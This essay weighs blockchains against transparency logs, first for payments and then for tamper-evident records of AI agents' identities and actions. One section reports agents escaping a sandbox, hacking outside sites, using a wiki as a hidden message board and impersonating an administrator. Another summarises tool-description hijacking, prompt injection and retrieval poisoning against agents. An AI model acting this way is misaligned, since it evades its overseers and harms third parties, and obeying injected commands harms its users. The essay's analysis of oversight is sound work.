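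Farokhnia and Goharshady argued in 2024 that such a bet could finance an attack, since the yearly trade in Bitcoin derivatives was over a thousand times the $6.8 billion they thought the machines would cost. David Rosenthal, the engineer who writes DSHR's Blog, found the technical argument sound but the plan impractical. Bitmain makes an estimated 82% of the machines, and even a patient attacker content with 30% of the network's power would need two years of Bitmain's output beyond what replaces old machines. Running them would take about 9.5 gigawatts. The bet would have to be about $83 billion, but outstanding Bitcoin options peaked at around $56 billion in 2025. Ordinary price swings would also have wiped out the bet in nine of that year's twelve months. A mining pool would already have the machines, but other people would notice 30% of the network's power disappearing for weeks.

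Rosenthal's calculation is persuasive about people who want to make money. A hostile government wouldn't need the bet to pay off, though it would still have to buy the machines or commandeer someone else's. Retired machines could also become a cheaper source of computing power, and their buyers would have little to lose if the price of bitcoin collapsed. Bitcoin's total computing power fell from 1,083 million trillion guesses a second in October 2025 to 953 million trillion in 2026, according to *Bitcoin Hashrate Remains Concentrated As US, Russia, And China Hold 65% Share* (Bitcoinist, 2026). It probably fell in part because mining companies were moving into AI data centres.

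Monero, a currency designed for privacy, has less protection of this kind because people mine it on ordinary processors. In August 2025 another blockchain network, Qubic, directed its miners' computers to mine Monero and advertised a "51% takeover". Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, traced 13,782 blocks to Qubic and found that its share averaged about 23%. The share approached or exceeded half in some hours but never over a whole day. Qubic used a tactic called selfish mining, keeping some blocks secret and releasing them later to displace other miners' work. This caused more and deeper reversals of recent blocks, but Qubic earned less than it would have by mining honestly. It used the proceeds to support the price of its own currency and may have valued the publicity, so the prospect of lower mining earnings may not have deterred it.

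Bitcoin supporters also told Budish that the community would undo an attack with a hard fork, perhaps changing the puzzle to make the attacker's chips useless. He agreed this might work, but it would mean relying on particular people, which Bitcoin was supposed to avoid. Changing the puzzle would also make honest miners' chips useless, and without specialised hardware the new version would be cheap to attack again. A bank that had lost billions would depend on the community's goodwill to get them back. Other critics expected the courts to catch the thief. Budish thought that plausible too, but then Bitcoin would rely on the courts for trust.

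He was more hopeful about using the blockchain only for occasional large payments with long waiting times, and settling small ones elsewhere. Fitting a thousand times as many payments into each block would also cut the cost of deterring a $1 billion attack from $25,000 to $25 per payment, unless the extra payments gave the attacker more to steal.

Ethereum punishes attackers without a collapse by confiscating the deposits behind conflicting blocks. Each of the two blocks needs the approval of two thirds of all deposits, so at least a third must have approved both and is at risk. Budish and two computer scientists proved that this penalty can work against an attacker with less than two thirds of the deposits, provided that messages arrive within a known time. A larger attacker can withdraw the money before the penalty takes effect. Someone with more than a third can also halt the network by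 refusing to approve anything, which Budish calculates would cost 0.09% of the honest deposits for a day and 4.68% for a week. Ethereum's documentation names two defences against an attacker with two thirds: the enormous cost of acquiring that share, and an agreement among users to switch to another fork.

### How concentrated the power is

Bitcoin had very few miners when it was most fragile. Blackburn, Huber and colleagues (2022) found in *Cooperation among an anonymous group protected Bitcoin during failures of decentralization* that 64 miners produced most of the coins between Bitcoin's launch and February 2011, when one bitcoin reached a dollar. An earlier estimate had put the community at 75,000 people. The researchers worked out which addresses belonged to the same miner partly from patterns in seemingly meaningless strings of characters that the software had put in the ledger. More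 than 99% of their matches agreed with what people had posted about their own addresses on forums.

The early Bitcoin network was about as secure as if five equal miners had run it. Nakamoto often held a majority during 2009, and at least 28 other miners each produced most of the blocks for about an hour at some point. In October 2010 one of them, an early user of graphics chips for mining, could have overpowered everyone else during five six-hour periods. Blackburn and colleagues found no evidence that anyone used such an opportunity.

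They attribute the miners' restraint to altruism, and cite laboratory games in which players could grab a growing prize or leave it for others. Most players learned to leave it, and did so more often in a large anonymous group than in a pair. Self-interest could also explain the restraint. Bitcoin could buy almost nothing before the middle of 2010, so there was little to steal, and the miners best placed to attack owned many coins that an attack would have made worthless. Some of the shorter streaks may have been luck, since a miner with 30% of the computing power will find six blocks in a row about once in 1,400 attempts. None of these explanations supports the claim that Bitcoin's design alone protected it, because the honest majority that the design required was sometimes missing.

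Most miners now belong to pools. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (b10c, 2025) identifies pools by the tags they leave in their blocks, and Hashrate Index has published more recent figures on pools' shares of mining.

| Pool | 2025 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 30% | 31.6% | 26.6% |
| AntPool | 19% | 15.3% | 21.0% |
| F2Pool | 10% | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| ViaBTC | 14.5% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
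| Three largest together | 63.5% | 58.3% | 64.0% |

The 2026 figures each cover about a week, so luck accounts for a percentage point or two. In October 2026, Foundry and AntPool together mined 47.6% of the blocks. A merchant would have to wait more than a week for a payment to be safe from an attacker with that share. Foundry, AntPool and F2Pool together would have a clear majority.

The operators don't own most of this computing power. Foundry runs a pool for other companies and does no mining itself, according to *Bitcoin mining giant Foundry adds new pool for privacy focused Zcash* (Fortune, 2026), and its members could move their machines to another pool if it attacked the network. But they might not notice at once, and in the meantime the operator decides which transactions go into blocks. A newer protocol, Stratum V2, lets individual miners choose the transactions. Pools with about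 75% of the computing power joined a working group on it in May 2026, but only two small pools were using it by the middle of the year, as *Bitcoin Hashrate Distribution* (Spark, 2026) reported. Schneier's point about manufacturers still holds. Bitmain, the dominant maker of mining machines, owns AntPool, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Pools for 2026*, and Rosenthal believes Bitmain controls or has close ties to all the other major pools.

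On Ethereum, someone who controls one third of the deposits can halt the network, and with two thirds they can rewrite its history. Lido, a service that stakes other people's ether, came close to one third in 2023 and had fallen to about a quarter by 2025. Like a mining pool, it has less control than its share suggests, because it spreads the deposits among dozens of companies that run the computers, but those companies still depend on Lido's software and rules.

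### The DAO

In 2016 Ethereum's users had to decide whether to override a smart contract, called The DAO, that had done what its code allowed. The DAO was an investment fund with no managers. People sent it ether, Ethereum's currency, in return for votes on its investments. Its terms gave the code precedence over any description in English. Within weeks it held ether worth about $150 million.

The contract's payout code sent ether before reducing the user's balance. On 17 June someone collected a payment with a program that requested the same payment again as soon as the ether arrived. The balance hadn't changed yet, so the contract paid again, and the program kept repeating the request. The thief moved more than $50 million worth of ether. Another rule in the contract prevented anyone from spending it for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to debate what to do.

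On 20 July most of them adopted a hard fork that took the ether back. The new software included a special rule that moved the ether to another contract, where investors could reclaim it, without the thief's signature. The old blocks stayed as they were, including the record of the theft, and every hash in the chain still matched. BreakerMag describes the fork as rolling back the loss, and Zegartowski (2019), in *Schneier in Wired*, cites it as proof that a network can vote to alter past blocks, although it altered none. The balances on a ledger depend on the rules people agree to apply to it, as well as on the history that hashes protect.

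The developers who wrote the fork couldn't impose it on miners, exchanges and users, who each had to choose to install the new software. A minority refused and kept the original chain going as Ethereum Classic, where the thief still had the ether. Schneier was right that people remained in charge, but they had looser control than a bank has over its accounts, because a bank's customers can't reject a reversal and keep using the old ledger.

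Ethereum's users have not repeated the rescue. In November 2017 a bug froze more than 500,000 ether in wallets made by the company Parity, and a proposal to release the money failed. In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit, and Ethereum's developers rejected calls to reverse the theft. Unlike a court, Ethereum's users have no duty to hear a victim's case or give reasons for their decision.

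### Which objections apply to every blockchain

Every blockchain depends on the people who write its software and decide whether to install changes. These may be a dozen banks on a permissioned ledger, while on Bitcoin they are a large and scattered group, so how much users must trust any one of them varies greatly. Schneier's distinction between verification and trust also applies to every blockchain, since no consensus mechanism can determine whether a seller will deliver.

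The lack of recourse comes from how people commonly use public blockchains, and they can change it. A programmer can add a waiting period to a smart contract or name an arbitrator with the power to freeze the money, and the members of a permissioned ledger can agree to reverse an entry. But someone could bribe or coerce the arbitrator, so users have to decide whether that worries them more than having no recourse. Losses at exchanges also come from a common practice, which is letting the exchange hold customers' keys. People can keep their own keys, but then they risk losing them.

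Budish's limit doesn't apply to permissioned ledgers, as he says, because their members are known and a court can punish them. On a public blockchain, the limit depends on how much an attacker could gain. A hash that records a document's date gives an attacker nothing to spend twice, but it shares the chain with payments. An attacker who reversed a block to recover a payment would also remove the hash, and its owner could submit it again only with a later date.

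Schneier's broadest claim, that any application could be equally secure without a blockchain, is the hardest to defend in general. It is true when the parties can find an institution they all accept, as most businesses can, but not for people who have good reason to fear the institutions available to them. His warning to businesses that tampering with audit records "is probably not your major security risk" is sounder, because a log that no one has tampered with can still contain a forged invoice.

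## The case for putting AI agents' identities and actions on a shared ledger

Advocates of blockchains for AI think that agents, unlike most businesses, will often deal with each other without an institution that both sides accept. For example, a travel company's agent may try to hire a translation agent it found a second ago, owned by a foreign firm the travel company has never heard of. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) call this setting an open agent network in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*. Its agents belong to different owners, join and leave freely, and have no common way to identify one another, check permissions, keep records or pay.

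Mistakes can also spread through such a network, because one agent's output may become another's instruction, evidence or reason to pay. If the translation agent gets a refund condition wrong, a booking agent may rely on the error and a third agent may pay for the result. Zhu and colleagues list five things the participants need to establish: who an agent is and what it can do, whether it has permission, where its information came from, whether a group decision can withstand bad members, and who is responsible and gets paid. They think a ledger can help because every company can read the same entries and no single one controls them. They would put only selected facts on the blockchain, such as an identity, a permission or a promise to pay, and leave the agents' reasoning off it.

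### Speed and self-reported logs

Tricia Wang runs the Advanced AI Society, an industry association that promotes what it calls "proof of control". She argued in an interview for *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'* (Roberts, 2026) that it will become impractical for people to approve agents' actions once agents make trillions of transactions. If a person needed ten seconds to check each one, a trillion transactions a year would keep about 1.4 million people busy full time. A company could ask people to check only large or unusual transactions, as banks do with card payments, but it would still need reliable records and software to find those transactions.

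Wang then asks whose software should monitor the agents. In one existing approach, which she calls "trust me, bro", companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their own agents. In the other, an outside evaluator such as METR monitors them, and the public trusts the evaluator. Her society wants agents to prove that their actions are authorised and to leave records that they can't falsify.

Her objection to self-reporting is strongest when money is in dispute. Suppose two companies' agents agree on a price and the companies later disagree about what it was. Each company has a log that it could have edited, so neither has much reason to accept the other's. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes anchoring records of agents' messages, tool use and human approvals to a blockchain. A company can keep the full record on its own computers and publish only a hash. If it later produces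 the record in a dispute, the other side can hash it and check the result against the published hash. The paper treats ordinary logging as essential and claims only that the blockchain adds evidence of tampering.

### The OpenAI incident

The advocates' main example comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine them, and hacked other organisations' sites, including Hugging Face, which developers use to share AI models. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation in August. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, systems from Anthropic and Meta also hacked third parties during testing.

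More cases came to light in September. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) described how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks together. In May they began making some edits under an administrator's name. One account copied the name but replaced a Latin "e" with the nearly identical Cyrillic letter. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it became public. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also confirmed that its agents visited websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission without the company noticing.

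These events support Wang's complaint about self-reporting, since outsiders had to rely on OpenAI to notice and disclose what its agents did. The false administrator also shows why a name is poor evidence of identity. The impostor didn't have the administrator's secret key, so asking for a digital signature would have exposed it.

It is less clear that a ledger would have prevented anything. The wiki didn't require signatures, and an agent can break into a website without presenting its authorisation. OpenAI could also have published a hash of the logs every minute without disclosing the break-ins, because a hash reveals nothing about a log's contents. The hashes would have helped later, when investigators wanted to know whether the logs they received were original.

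Investigators would also need to know whether the logs were complete. *Proof of Execution* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' actions as they happen, separates assumptions that rest on cryptography from assumptions about how a company has set up its system. The strongest assumption about the setup is that the record includes every action. To ensure this, the proposal gives the credentials for outside systems only to the component that carries out approved actions, so the agent has to go through that component, which records each action. This is good engineering, but it works only if the agent has no other way to reach those systems, and the OpenAI agents got out of an environment that was supposed to have no way out.

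### Proof-of-Control

The Advanced AI Society introduced version 0.1 of its standard, Proof-of-Control, on 23 September 2026. LF Decentralized Trust, the Linux Foundation's arm for blockchain and related projects, hosts the standard. According to LF Decentralized Trust's *Who's Watching the Machines?* (2026), an agent must produce tamper-evident evidence that it "stayed within its given controls", and the evidence must point to a known operator. The standard covers six domains: provenance, privacy, portability, authorization, identity and security. The system generates the evidence while the agent is acting, so nobody has to rely on the operator's later account. Any third party, particularly buyers, insurers and regulators, should be able to check the evidence without special access.

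For the agent that pays a firm's suppliers, the evidence might be the firm's identity, the rule that the agent may pay only approved suppliers and only up to 5,000 dollars, and a proof, made at the time of each payment, that the payment met the rule. An insurer could check all this without access to the firm's computers. The evidence would show only whether the agent followed the rule, not whether the rule was sensible.

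*How Do You Prove an AI Agent Was Authorized to Act?*, by insumermodel, argues that authorisation is harder for agents than for people. Companies often give software an access key that works for a fixed period. If an agent gets a 90-day key for a project that ends on day 3, the key will keep working for another 87 days unless somebody cancels it. The article recommends checking permission again at every request and returning a signed answer. It also describes how the Proof-of-Control initiative ranks evidence, from lowest to highest, as self-verifiable, independently verifiable or cryptographically verifiable. The article comes from a vendor that sells such signed answers and places its own product at the highest level. The vendor's signature proves that it gave the answer, but the customer still relies on the vendor to have checked correctly.

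One can accept the society's case for independent evidence without accepting that the evidence belongs on a blockchain. The launch announcement for Proof-of-Control calls for evidence that reveals tampering and that anyone can check, but it doesn't mention blockchains. Wang told Roberts that the checking would rely partly on distributed ledgers and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. A transparency log, which is an append-only signed log run by a named operator, may be able to provide such evidence too. The Linux Foundation has also taken on TRACE, a standard that gets its evidence about agents from hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of which code it is running.

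### Who is behind the proposals

Many of the people promoting Proof-of-Control come from the cryptocurrency business. The society's chair, Sheila Warren, was the founding chief executive of the Crypto Council for Innovation, an industry alliance she still advises, according to Constellation Research's *Sheila Warren*. Michael Casey, whom other pages name as chairman, founded a company that runs events promoting "proofs of human authority for AI agents", according to HOL's *Michael Casey*. Roberts lists Chris Giancarlo, a former US financial regulator nicknamed "Crypto Dad", among the society's members.

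The Advanced AI Society launched the initiative at a panel in Davos during the week of the World Economic Forum. Its invitation, *How Do We Know We Can Trust Agents?*, lists Edge & Node, a blockchain infrastructure company that sells a wallet for agents, as the sponsor. One of the speakers was an executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The invitation describes the society's purpose as "activating the Proof-of-Control market". TRACE also has backers with a commercial interest, since AMD and Intel sell chips that can produce attestations.

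Roberts also found Bruce Schneier and the technology writer Clay Shirky on the society's advisory board. Schneier is a surprising member because he wrote an essay against blockchains, although he did think chains of hashes were useful. His seat on the board is better evidence that the problem is real than that a blockchain solves it. The argument that a company shouldn't be the only witness to its agents' conduct is equally good whoever makes it, but several of the people making it also sell ledgers, wallets or payment services, so the other backers' interests matter most in judging whether a blockchain is the solution.

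### One purchase between two agents

Suppose the firm's payment agent needs a credit report on a new supplier, and another company's agent sells such reports for 50 cents each. The two companies have never dealt with each other.

The buyer can look for a seller through ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard that developers from Google, Coinbase, the Ethereum Foundation and the wallet maker MetaMask proposed in August 2025. It defines three public registries, each a smart contract. The identity registry gives every agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services and how to reach it. The number is a token that the agent's owner controls with a secret key and can sell.

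Anyone can quote a number from a public list, so the buyer asks for proof that it belongs to the seller. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) sets out a procedure for a similar type of identifier. The buyer chooses a new message, the seller signs it with the secret key, and the buyer checks the signature against the public key registered for that identifier. Because the message is new each time, an impostor can't reuse an old signature. The paper treats this as only one part of an agent's identity and recommends computational, behavioural and social checks as well.

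Next the buyer consults the reputation registry, where earlier customers can post scores with a link to further details. The buyer may also find an entry in the third registry, which is for validation. The seller posts a hash of some work there and names a validator, who examines the work, perhaps by repeating the computation or checking an attestation, and posts a result from 0 to 100. A participant in the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, pointed out that a failed check is different from one that could not run. A plain yes or no would hide this difference. If a seller's server is down for an hour, the seller has not necessarily altered its file.

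The buyer then pays through x402, a Coinbase protocol named after "402 Payment Required", a web status code that was almost unused for decades. When the buyer requests the report, the seller's server replies with this code, a price and a payment address. The buyer's agent signs a short-lived, single-use authorisation to pay exactly 50 cents to that address, then resends the request with the signature attached. The seller, or a service acting for it, checks the signature and submits the payment to a blockchain, usually in USDC, a digital currency designed to be worth one dollar. The seller's server then returns the report. The buyer has not opened an account or given anyone a card number, and the exchange can take a few seconds.

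Afterwards the buyer can rate the seller, and either company can publish a hash of its log.

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity entry | The holder of a certain key registered this agent | Whether the agent can do what its file advertises |
| Signed message | The seller controls that key now | Which program is using the key |
| Reputation scores | Certain addresses posted these scores | Whether their owners were ever customers |
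| Validation result | A named validator gave this score to this work | Whether the validator was competent and honest |
| Payment | The buyer's key authorised 50 cents, and the seller's address received it | Whether the buyer's owner wanted the report, and whether it arrived |
| Hash of a log | Nobody has changed the log since that time | Whether the log was complete and true to begin with |

The payment is the most reliable entry because, like a bitcoin payment, it happens on the ledger itself. But *AAuth in a Working Agent Fleet* explains that an x402 signature proves only that the payer holds the wallet's key. Other payment systems add evidence of what the owner wanted. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which chuycepeda describes in *Proof-enance*, uses three layers of signatures: one for identity, which lasts about a year; one for the owner's intention, which lasts between minutes and 30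 days; and one for the particular action, which lasts seconds. A seller can use these to check that a person authorised this kind of purchase.

The credit report itself travels over the web and isn't recorded on the ledger. If the seller sends a blank page, the ledger will permanently show that the buyer paid, but not what the buyer received. *evidence.\* family* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, describes three kinds of evidence now available after an agent has acted: operators' logs, which outsiders can't verify; platforms' audit records, which the platforms themselves control; and payment receipts, which cover only the payment. The public list of issues for x402 includes a request for "tamper-evident proof of agent action after payment". The seller could provide some of that proof by signing a hash of the report, so that the buyer could later prove what it had received.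 Someone would still have to judge whether the supplier's credit was as good as the report claimed.

### How people use the registries

The reputation registry has worked badly so far. *Attested Agent Payment Authorization* (2026), another draft standard, cites a study of ERC-8004 that included its use on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum. On Base, 93.8% of the reviewers had never made a payment, and they wrote 94.9% of the reviews. The others had made a payment, but not necessarily to the agent they reviewed. The median cost of moving an agent's score was $0.0027, about 1/260 of the median agent's payment volume of $0.70.

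This is the Sybil problem again, without proof of work to limit it. A reviewer on ERC-8004 needs only a new key and a tiny fee. A good score also stays with the agent's number when the owner sells it, so a buyer could acquire a reputation someone else earned. The draft that cites these figures recommends that agents use attestations, and its case is stronger if keys and scores look inadequate. But the reviews and payments are on a public ledger, so anyone can repeat the count, whereas a private rating site could have hidden the same problem.

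A registry could count only reviews with proof of payment, which would make false reviews more expensive. A seller could still pay itself through a second wallet, since it would get most of the money back.

Larger companies are meanwhile letting agents do more with money. In late September 2026 Cloudflare, which provides security and delivery services for websites, released tools that let businesses charge agents in USDC, and Robinhood let its 29 million customers use OpenAI and Anthropic agents to trade stocks and cryptocurrency, Roberts reports. Cloudflare's customers may well sell to agents they know nothing about, the situation advocates of a shared ledger have in mind. Robinhood's customers all deal with the same regulated broker, which keeps the records and can correct mistakes. If most agents end up working through companies like Robinhood, far fewer will need a ledger that no one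 owns.

### FICO's ledger for model development

Companies have also used blockchains to record how they build a model. Bousquette's Wall Street Journal article *AI Has a Trust Problem. Can Blockchain Help?* describes one such system at FICO, the data-analytics firm known for its credit scores, which was then using it only internally. Scott Zoldi, FICO's chief analytics officer, told her that the system could track which data went into a model, when, and who put it there, as well as the steps people took to check the data. Development teams already try to keep such records, but he thought a blockchain made it easier to create ones that everyone shares and trusts. He acknowledged that it wouldn't prevent bias or explain a particular answer, but it would give an auditor records to check when a model went wrong.

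Scott duFour, the chief information officer of the payments company Fleetcor, favoured better oversight of AI but said that using blockchain for it was "a little like a hammer looking for a nail". He thought it could increase trust only alongside tools that help designers understand a model's predictions. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, liked the idea but considered it ahead of the market, and rated its importance to her clients at about three out of ten. Mrinal Manohar, whose company Casper Labs was building a similar product with IBM, replied that blockchain had a better chance in AI governance than in supply chains, because firms already had established ways to track goods but not to govern AI.

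DuFour's objection is stronger against FICO's internal ledger than against a ledger for agents with different owners. FICO's developers all work for one company, which can decide how they keep records and discipline anyone who falsifies them. FICO also controls the ledger, so it would do little to reassure an outsider who suspected the company of rewriting the history. A bank or regulator with its own copy would have more reassurance, because FICO could not change that copy.

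### Limits that the survey concedes

Zhu and colleagues support blockchains for agents, so their concessions carry some weight. They accept that a ledger cannot determine whether a model's reasoning is correct, the information it retrieved is true, its use of a tool is safe, or several agents have reached a sound decision together. They also warn that agents may advertise capabilities nobody can verify. A registry preserves these claims without testing them. The ERC-8004 specification likewise says it can't guarantee that advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

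Some of the attacks in the survey would leave no errors in the ledger. Many agents choose tools by reading their descriptions. In an attack called ToolHijacker, the attacker adds a malicious description to the tool library so that the agent picks the attacker's tool. The agent may have a valid identity and permission to use any tool in the library, and the ledger would accurately record its choice. Language models also receive their instructions and outside material as one stream of text, so they may follow a command hidden in an email or a web page. If the command is to pay someone, the agent signs the payment with its genuine key.

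Other attackers plant a few false texts in the collection that an agent consults, which can be enough to make the agent give the answer they want. A hash of each text would let investigators later identify which one misled the agent and whether anyone had since altered it. But when the agent makes its decision, the false text has as valid a hash as a true one. Zhu and colleagues therefore want agents to have access controls, monitoring while they run, and separate checks on the meaning of what they read, whether or not their owners use a blockchain.

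## Whether AI records need a blockchain, and whether they are true

The firm whose agent pays suppliers could keep the agent's log on its own server and sign every entry, without a blockchain. Its auditor would still worry that the firm had altered the log since March, or that an entry was false from the start. A blockchain can expose alterations, as can a much cheaper design called a transparency log, but neither can show whether an entry is true.

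### How a transparency log works

A single named operator runs a transparency log, but outsiders can check it for tampering without a consensus mechanism. The operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, as Bitcoin does with the payments in a block. It periodically signs a checkpoint, which states the root of the tree and the number of entries.

To confirm that the log contains the March payment, the auditor asks for an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes beside the path from the entry up to the root. The auditor hashes the entry, joins the result with the first hash in the proof, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each remaining hash. If the final hash matches the one in the checkpoint, the entry is in the log. Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below, so a log of a million entries has 20 levels (2^20 is 1,048,576) and the proof contains 20 hashes.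 At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 640 bytes, and for a billion entries it would be 960 bytes.

The firm might remove the entry later, so the auditor also asks for a consistency proof, which shows that a newer tree begins with all the older entries, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the log had four entries at one checkpoint and eight at the next. The old root now covers the left half of the new tree, so the operator sends only one hash, the root of the right half. The auditor joins it to the old root, hashes the pair, and compares the result with the new root. If the firm had altered any of the first four entries, the hashes would not match. Other log sizes can require more hashes, but the proof grows only with the height of the tree.

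This works only if the auditor has kept the old root. *Verifiable data structures*, a guide from the developers of open-source log software at transparency.dev, warns that without a history of roots, an operator could alter a record and recalculate the whole tree undetected. It advises operators to publish their roots widely, as the timestamping services did when they printed hashes in a newspaper.

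### Different logs for different readers

A firm can pass both checks and still cheat by keeping two logs. It could show its auditor a log in which the agent paid 4,000 dollars in March, and show its insurer one in which the agent paid nothing. Each log would have valid signatures and grow consistently from one checkpoint to the next. Computer scientists call this a split-view attack. The auditor and the insurer may never think to compare checkpoints, but if they did, they would find two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed with the firm's key.

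Independent organisations called witnesses can do the comparing for them. A witness remembers the last checkpoint it signed, asks for a consistency proof when the operator presents a new one, and signs only if the proof is valid. Readers can require signatures from a quorum of witnesses before they accept an inclusion proof, as the specification *tlog cosignature* recommends. The firm's payments can stay confidential because witnesses don't need to read the entries. Witnesses check a few hundred bytes at a time, whereas every full Bitcoin node checks every payment.

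The size of the quorum depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Suppose there are n witnesses, f of them will sign anything, and readers demand k signatures. An operator with two versions of the log needs 2k signatures in total. The dishonest witnesses can sign both versions, which gives 2f signatures, but each honest witness will sign only one, which gives n − f more. The attack is therefore impossible if

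2k > n + f

With ten witnesses, two of them dishonest, a quorum of seven is enough. Readers can't demand more than eight signatures, because the dishonest witnesses could then stop the log by refusing to sign. In general k can be no larger than n − f, and both conditions can hold only if fewer than a third of the witnesses are dishonest. Blockchains that vote by deposit usually need the same proportion of honest depositors. Both designs therefore assume honesty, but with witnesses the assumption is about a short list of named organisations. The auditor and the insurer must also rely on the same witnesses, or on lists that overlap enough, since an operator could otherwise show each of them a different log.

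A public blockchain can also do the witnesses' job. The firm publishes its latest root there every hour, and all its readers look in the same place. To prevent the firm from publishing two series of roots on Bitcoin, readers accept a root only if the transaction containing it spends a coin left over from the transaction with the previous root. The firm can't spend that coin twice, so it can't split the series. Bitcoin's fees in October 2026 came to about $1,700 per block, which a few thousand transactions typically share, so publishing a root cost roughly a dollar or less, however many entries it covered. The drawback is that readers can't rule out a split until the next root is on the chain and several blocks have followed it.

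Neither method requires the entries to be on a blockchain. A consensus mechanism adds a way to continue after a disagreement. If a log's operator splits it into conflicting versions, a large enough quorum ensures that at most one version can gather enough signatures, and the log may stop. A payment network can't stop whenever someone tries to spend a coin twice, so its nodes need a rule for choosing one branch. An auditor has less use for such a rule, because two conflicting logs are already a reason not to trust the firm.

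### Logs and signatures in use

The largest working example is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs in which a website's owner can look for certificates they never requested. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, and any one of them can issue a certificate for any site. Engineers at Google designed the system after several authorities had issued certificates to the wrong people. Chrome, Safari and Brave now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed promises from log operators to include it. In 2015, Google found in the logs that Symantec, then a leading authority, had issued certificates for google.com without permission.

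*CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) counts six log operators and 13 organisations that monitor the logs, and finds that the system depends on the operators more than its designers intended. A certificate usually needs promises from only two logs, and the authority chooses which two. An operator could break its promise or show different logs to different people. Researchers proposed that browsers and monitors exchange checkpoints to catch this, but nobody standardised or deployed the idea.

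Kong and colleagues' remedy doesn't use a blockchain either. The monitors compare what each log has sent them and jointly sign the result, and browsers then download it. The prototype ran with 32 monitors and could tolerate eight dishonest ones. The remedy requires a majority of monitors to be honest and messages between the honest ones to arrive within a known time.

Browser makers are meanwhile building public logging into the certificate itself, using a design described in the draft standard *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Today an authority signs a certificate and then sends it to the logs. Under the new scheme, according to transparency.dev, the authority logs the certificate first, then signs a checkpoint and collects further signatures from witnesses and from organisations that keep copies of the log. An authority can't issue such a certificate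 without including it in a public tree, according to Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026). The Chrome team is testing the design on real traffic with Cloudflare and plans the first public certificates for early 2027.

Apple uses a public log to restrict what its own AI servers can run. *Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2024, describes how an iPhone sends a request to a server only if the server's chip attests that it is running software whose hash is in the log. Apple could still write software that spied on users, but it would have to log the hash before any phone would send data to it. Apple promises to publish each version within 90 days of logging it. Outside researchers might therefore not find the spying for three months, but Apple could not later deny having approved the software. In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres.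 *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a new append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, and a requirement for attestations from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak users' data. Apple still commissions an outside auditor to examine its controls over how servers join the service.

Publishers of AI models have a simpler need, which is to let people confirm that a downloaded model is the one the publisher released. NVIDIA describes a format that lists the hash of every file in a model, including the weights and settings, and puts one signature over the whole list. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's and Google's model-sharing sites, NGC and Kaggle, have adopted it. Publishers can also put each signature in a transparency log, so that a company can notice if "a rogue insider" (Sigstore, *Taming the Wild West of ML*) releases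 a model in its name. Google (2025) says its guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training system. NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, so a model sabotaged during training would still get a valid signature.

Photographs and videos can carry signed histories as well. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others set up in 2021, maintains a standard for such histories, which it calls content credentials. A camera, an editing program or an AI image generator attaches a hash of the picture and a record of how it was made, and signs both. Viewers check the signature against a list of approved certificates and don't need a ledger. Taking a screenshot removes the credentials, so a picture without them isn't necessarily fake.

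AI agents may soon have a system of this kind for their names. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intended to launch the Agent Name Service, which builds on the domain names that websites already use. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) is a draft of the protocol, in which a registrar checks that the applicant controls a domain. The registrar then issues one certificate for the server and another for that version of the agent, and records every later change in a transparency log. This does much the same job as the identity registry in ERC-8004, and a buyer who sees an agent under a bank's domain also learns which bank is behind it. GoDaddy, a backer of the service that sells domain names, has proposed a checkpoint format with a company called Hashgraph Online for publishing the log's root on a shared ledger. In that design the ledger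 supplements the log, and the agents' records don't depend on it.

### When a public blockchain is worth its cost

A public blockchain is clearly useful when an entry transfers an asset, as a bitcoin payment does, or when a smart contract has to act on the entry. The order of entries then determines who owns what, so someone will always have a reason to dispute it.

For records that serve only as evidence, the case for a blockchain depends on whether the parties can agree on witnesses. A firm, its bank and its insurer can probably agree on ten organisations that would not all conspire with the firm. Companies in two hostile countries may not be able to, especially if one government could order most of the candidates to sign. A log's operator can also refuse an entry, such as a complaint about its own conduct, or go out of business. Anyone who pays the fee can put a hash on a public blockchain,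 unless miners with most of the computing power agree to exclude it.

Protecting old records is another good use of a blockchain. Someone who stole the keys of a log's operator and enough of its witnesses ten years from now could sign a false log and date it 2026. Anyone who had kept a checkpoint of the real log could expose the fraud, but a newcomer might be fooled. To backdate a root on Bitcoin, the thief would have to redo ten years of proof of work.

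Most companies' AI logs meet none of these conditions. When a log does meet one, occasionally publishing its root on a blockchain is usually enough. A log with good witnesses could also supply the tamper-evident records that the Proof-of-Control standard requires.

### False entries and missing entries

Witnesses and miners can agree on an entry that is untrue. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* observes that "Lies can also be recorded in logs" and compares a log to a shop's security cameras, which prevent theft only if someone is watching. Someone who understands the entries therefore has to read them soon after they are recorded. That person should download the entire log, because an operator's search page could leave out an important entry.

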